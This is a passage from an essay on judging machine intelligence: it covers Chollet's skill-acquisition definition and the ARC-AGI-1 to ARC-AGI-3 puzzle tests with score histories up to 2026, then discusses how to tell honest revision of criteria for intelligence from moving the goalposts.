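A system scores highly if it starts with little knowledge, gets little practice, and still copes with situations very unlike those it has met. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games to surpass the best players, whereas a person playing ten games a day for forty years would play 146,000.

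This measure helps judge whether a machine can handle something new. It is less relevant to the claim that human intelligence is an upper bound. A patient who wants the best diagnosis, for example, won't care how many scans the machine had to study.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published a test called ARC (later ARC-AGI-1) along with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that wide reading gives little advantage.

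ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, says people can solve all of these games.

| Test | Published | Early scores of general-purpose models | Later scores |
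|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020); 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024); 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 10% | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Language models took about five years to do well on the first test, less than one on the second, and a few months on the third. Companies can train models on thousands of similar puzzles, so some of the progress may be the kind of skill Chollet said engineers could buy. This training is harder to do for a new type of test, which is one reason to keep making new types.

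ARC Prize reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it sees and remembers. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory-management features that OpenAI designed. The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models. But a model and its software are still a machine, so the higher score is also evidence of what machines can do, provided OpenAI didn't tailor the features to these games.

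OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, while ARC Prize said that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Chollet had already written in December 2024, when o3 did well on the first test, that passing ARC-AGI doesn't amount to AGI, so this doesn't look like the AI effect, with a foundation losing faith in its own test as soon as a machine passes. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, and this criterion has stayed the same while the tests have changed.

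However, this criterion covers only tasks that people still do better than machines. A machine could fail it for decades because of some odd gap in its abilities while doing most intellectual work better than people do.

### Telling revision from evasion

A change of standard is more likely to be honest, rather than an excuse, if the critic stated the new criterion before a machine met the old one and if people meet the new criterion themselves.

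Chollet's criterion passes on both counts because he stated it in advance and based it on what ordinary people can do. Searle's also passes, because he said in 1980 that perfect answers wouldn't be enough, and nobody doubts that people understand their own language. This shows that neither is changing the rules to suit the result, but not that either is right.

Monin writes that people commonly respond to each advance in AI by saying it isn't real intelligence but "just mimicry and pattern matching". He points out that people also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts. If any use of imitation meant that a machine wasn't intelligent, people wouldn't be intelligent either. A critic with a more specific objection, such as that the machine can't go beyond its examples, needs to say how far beyond them a person can go.

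Failing the first question shouldn't automatically disqualify someone, because people learn from surprises. A person can honestly decide, after a machine succeeds at a task, that the task needed less thought than they expected. But they should be able to explain what they learned from how the machine did it, and to say now what would change their mind next time. Enthusiasts can fail the first question too, by choosing whichever test a new model has just passed.

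Suppose a critic says today that machines won't think until a robot can clean an unfamiliar kitchen. No machine can do that reliably yet, so the critic has stated the criterion in advance, and most adults meet it. But someone paralysed from the neck down can think and can't clean a kitchen. Cleaning a kitchen is therefore a fair test of whether machines can do everything most people do, but not of whether they think.
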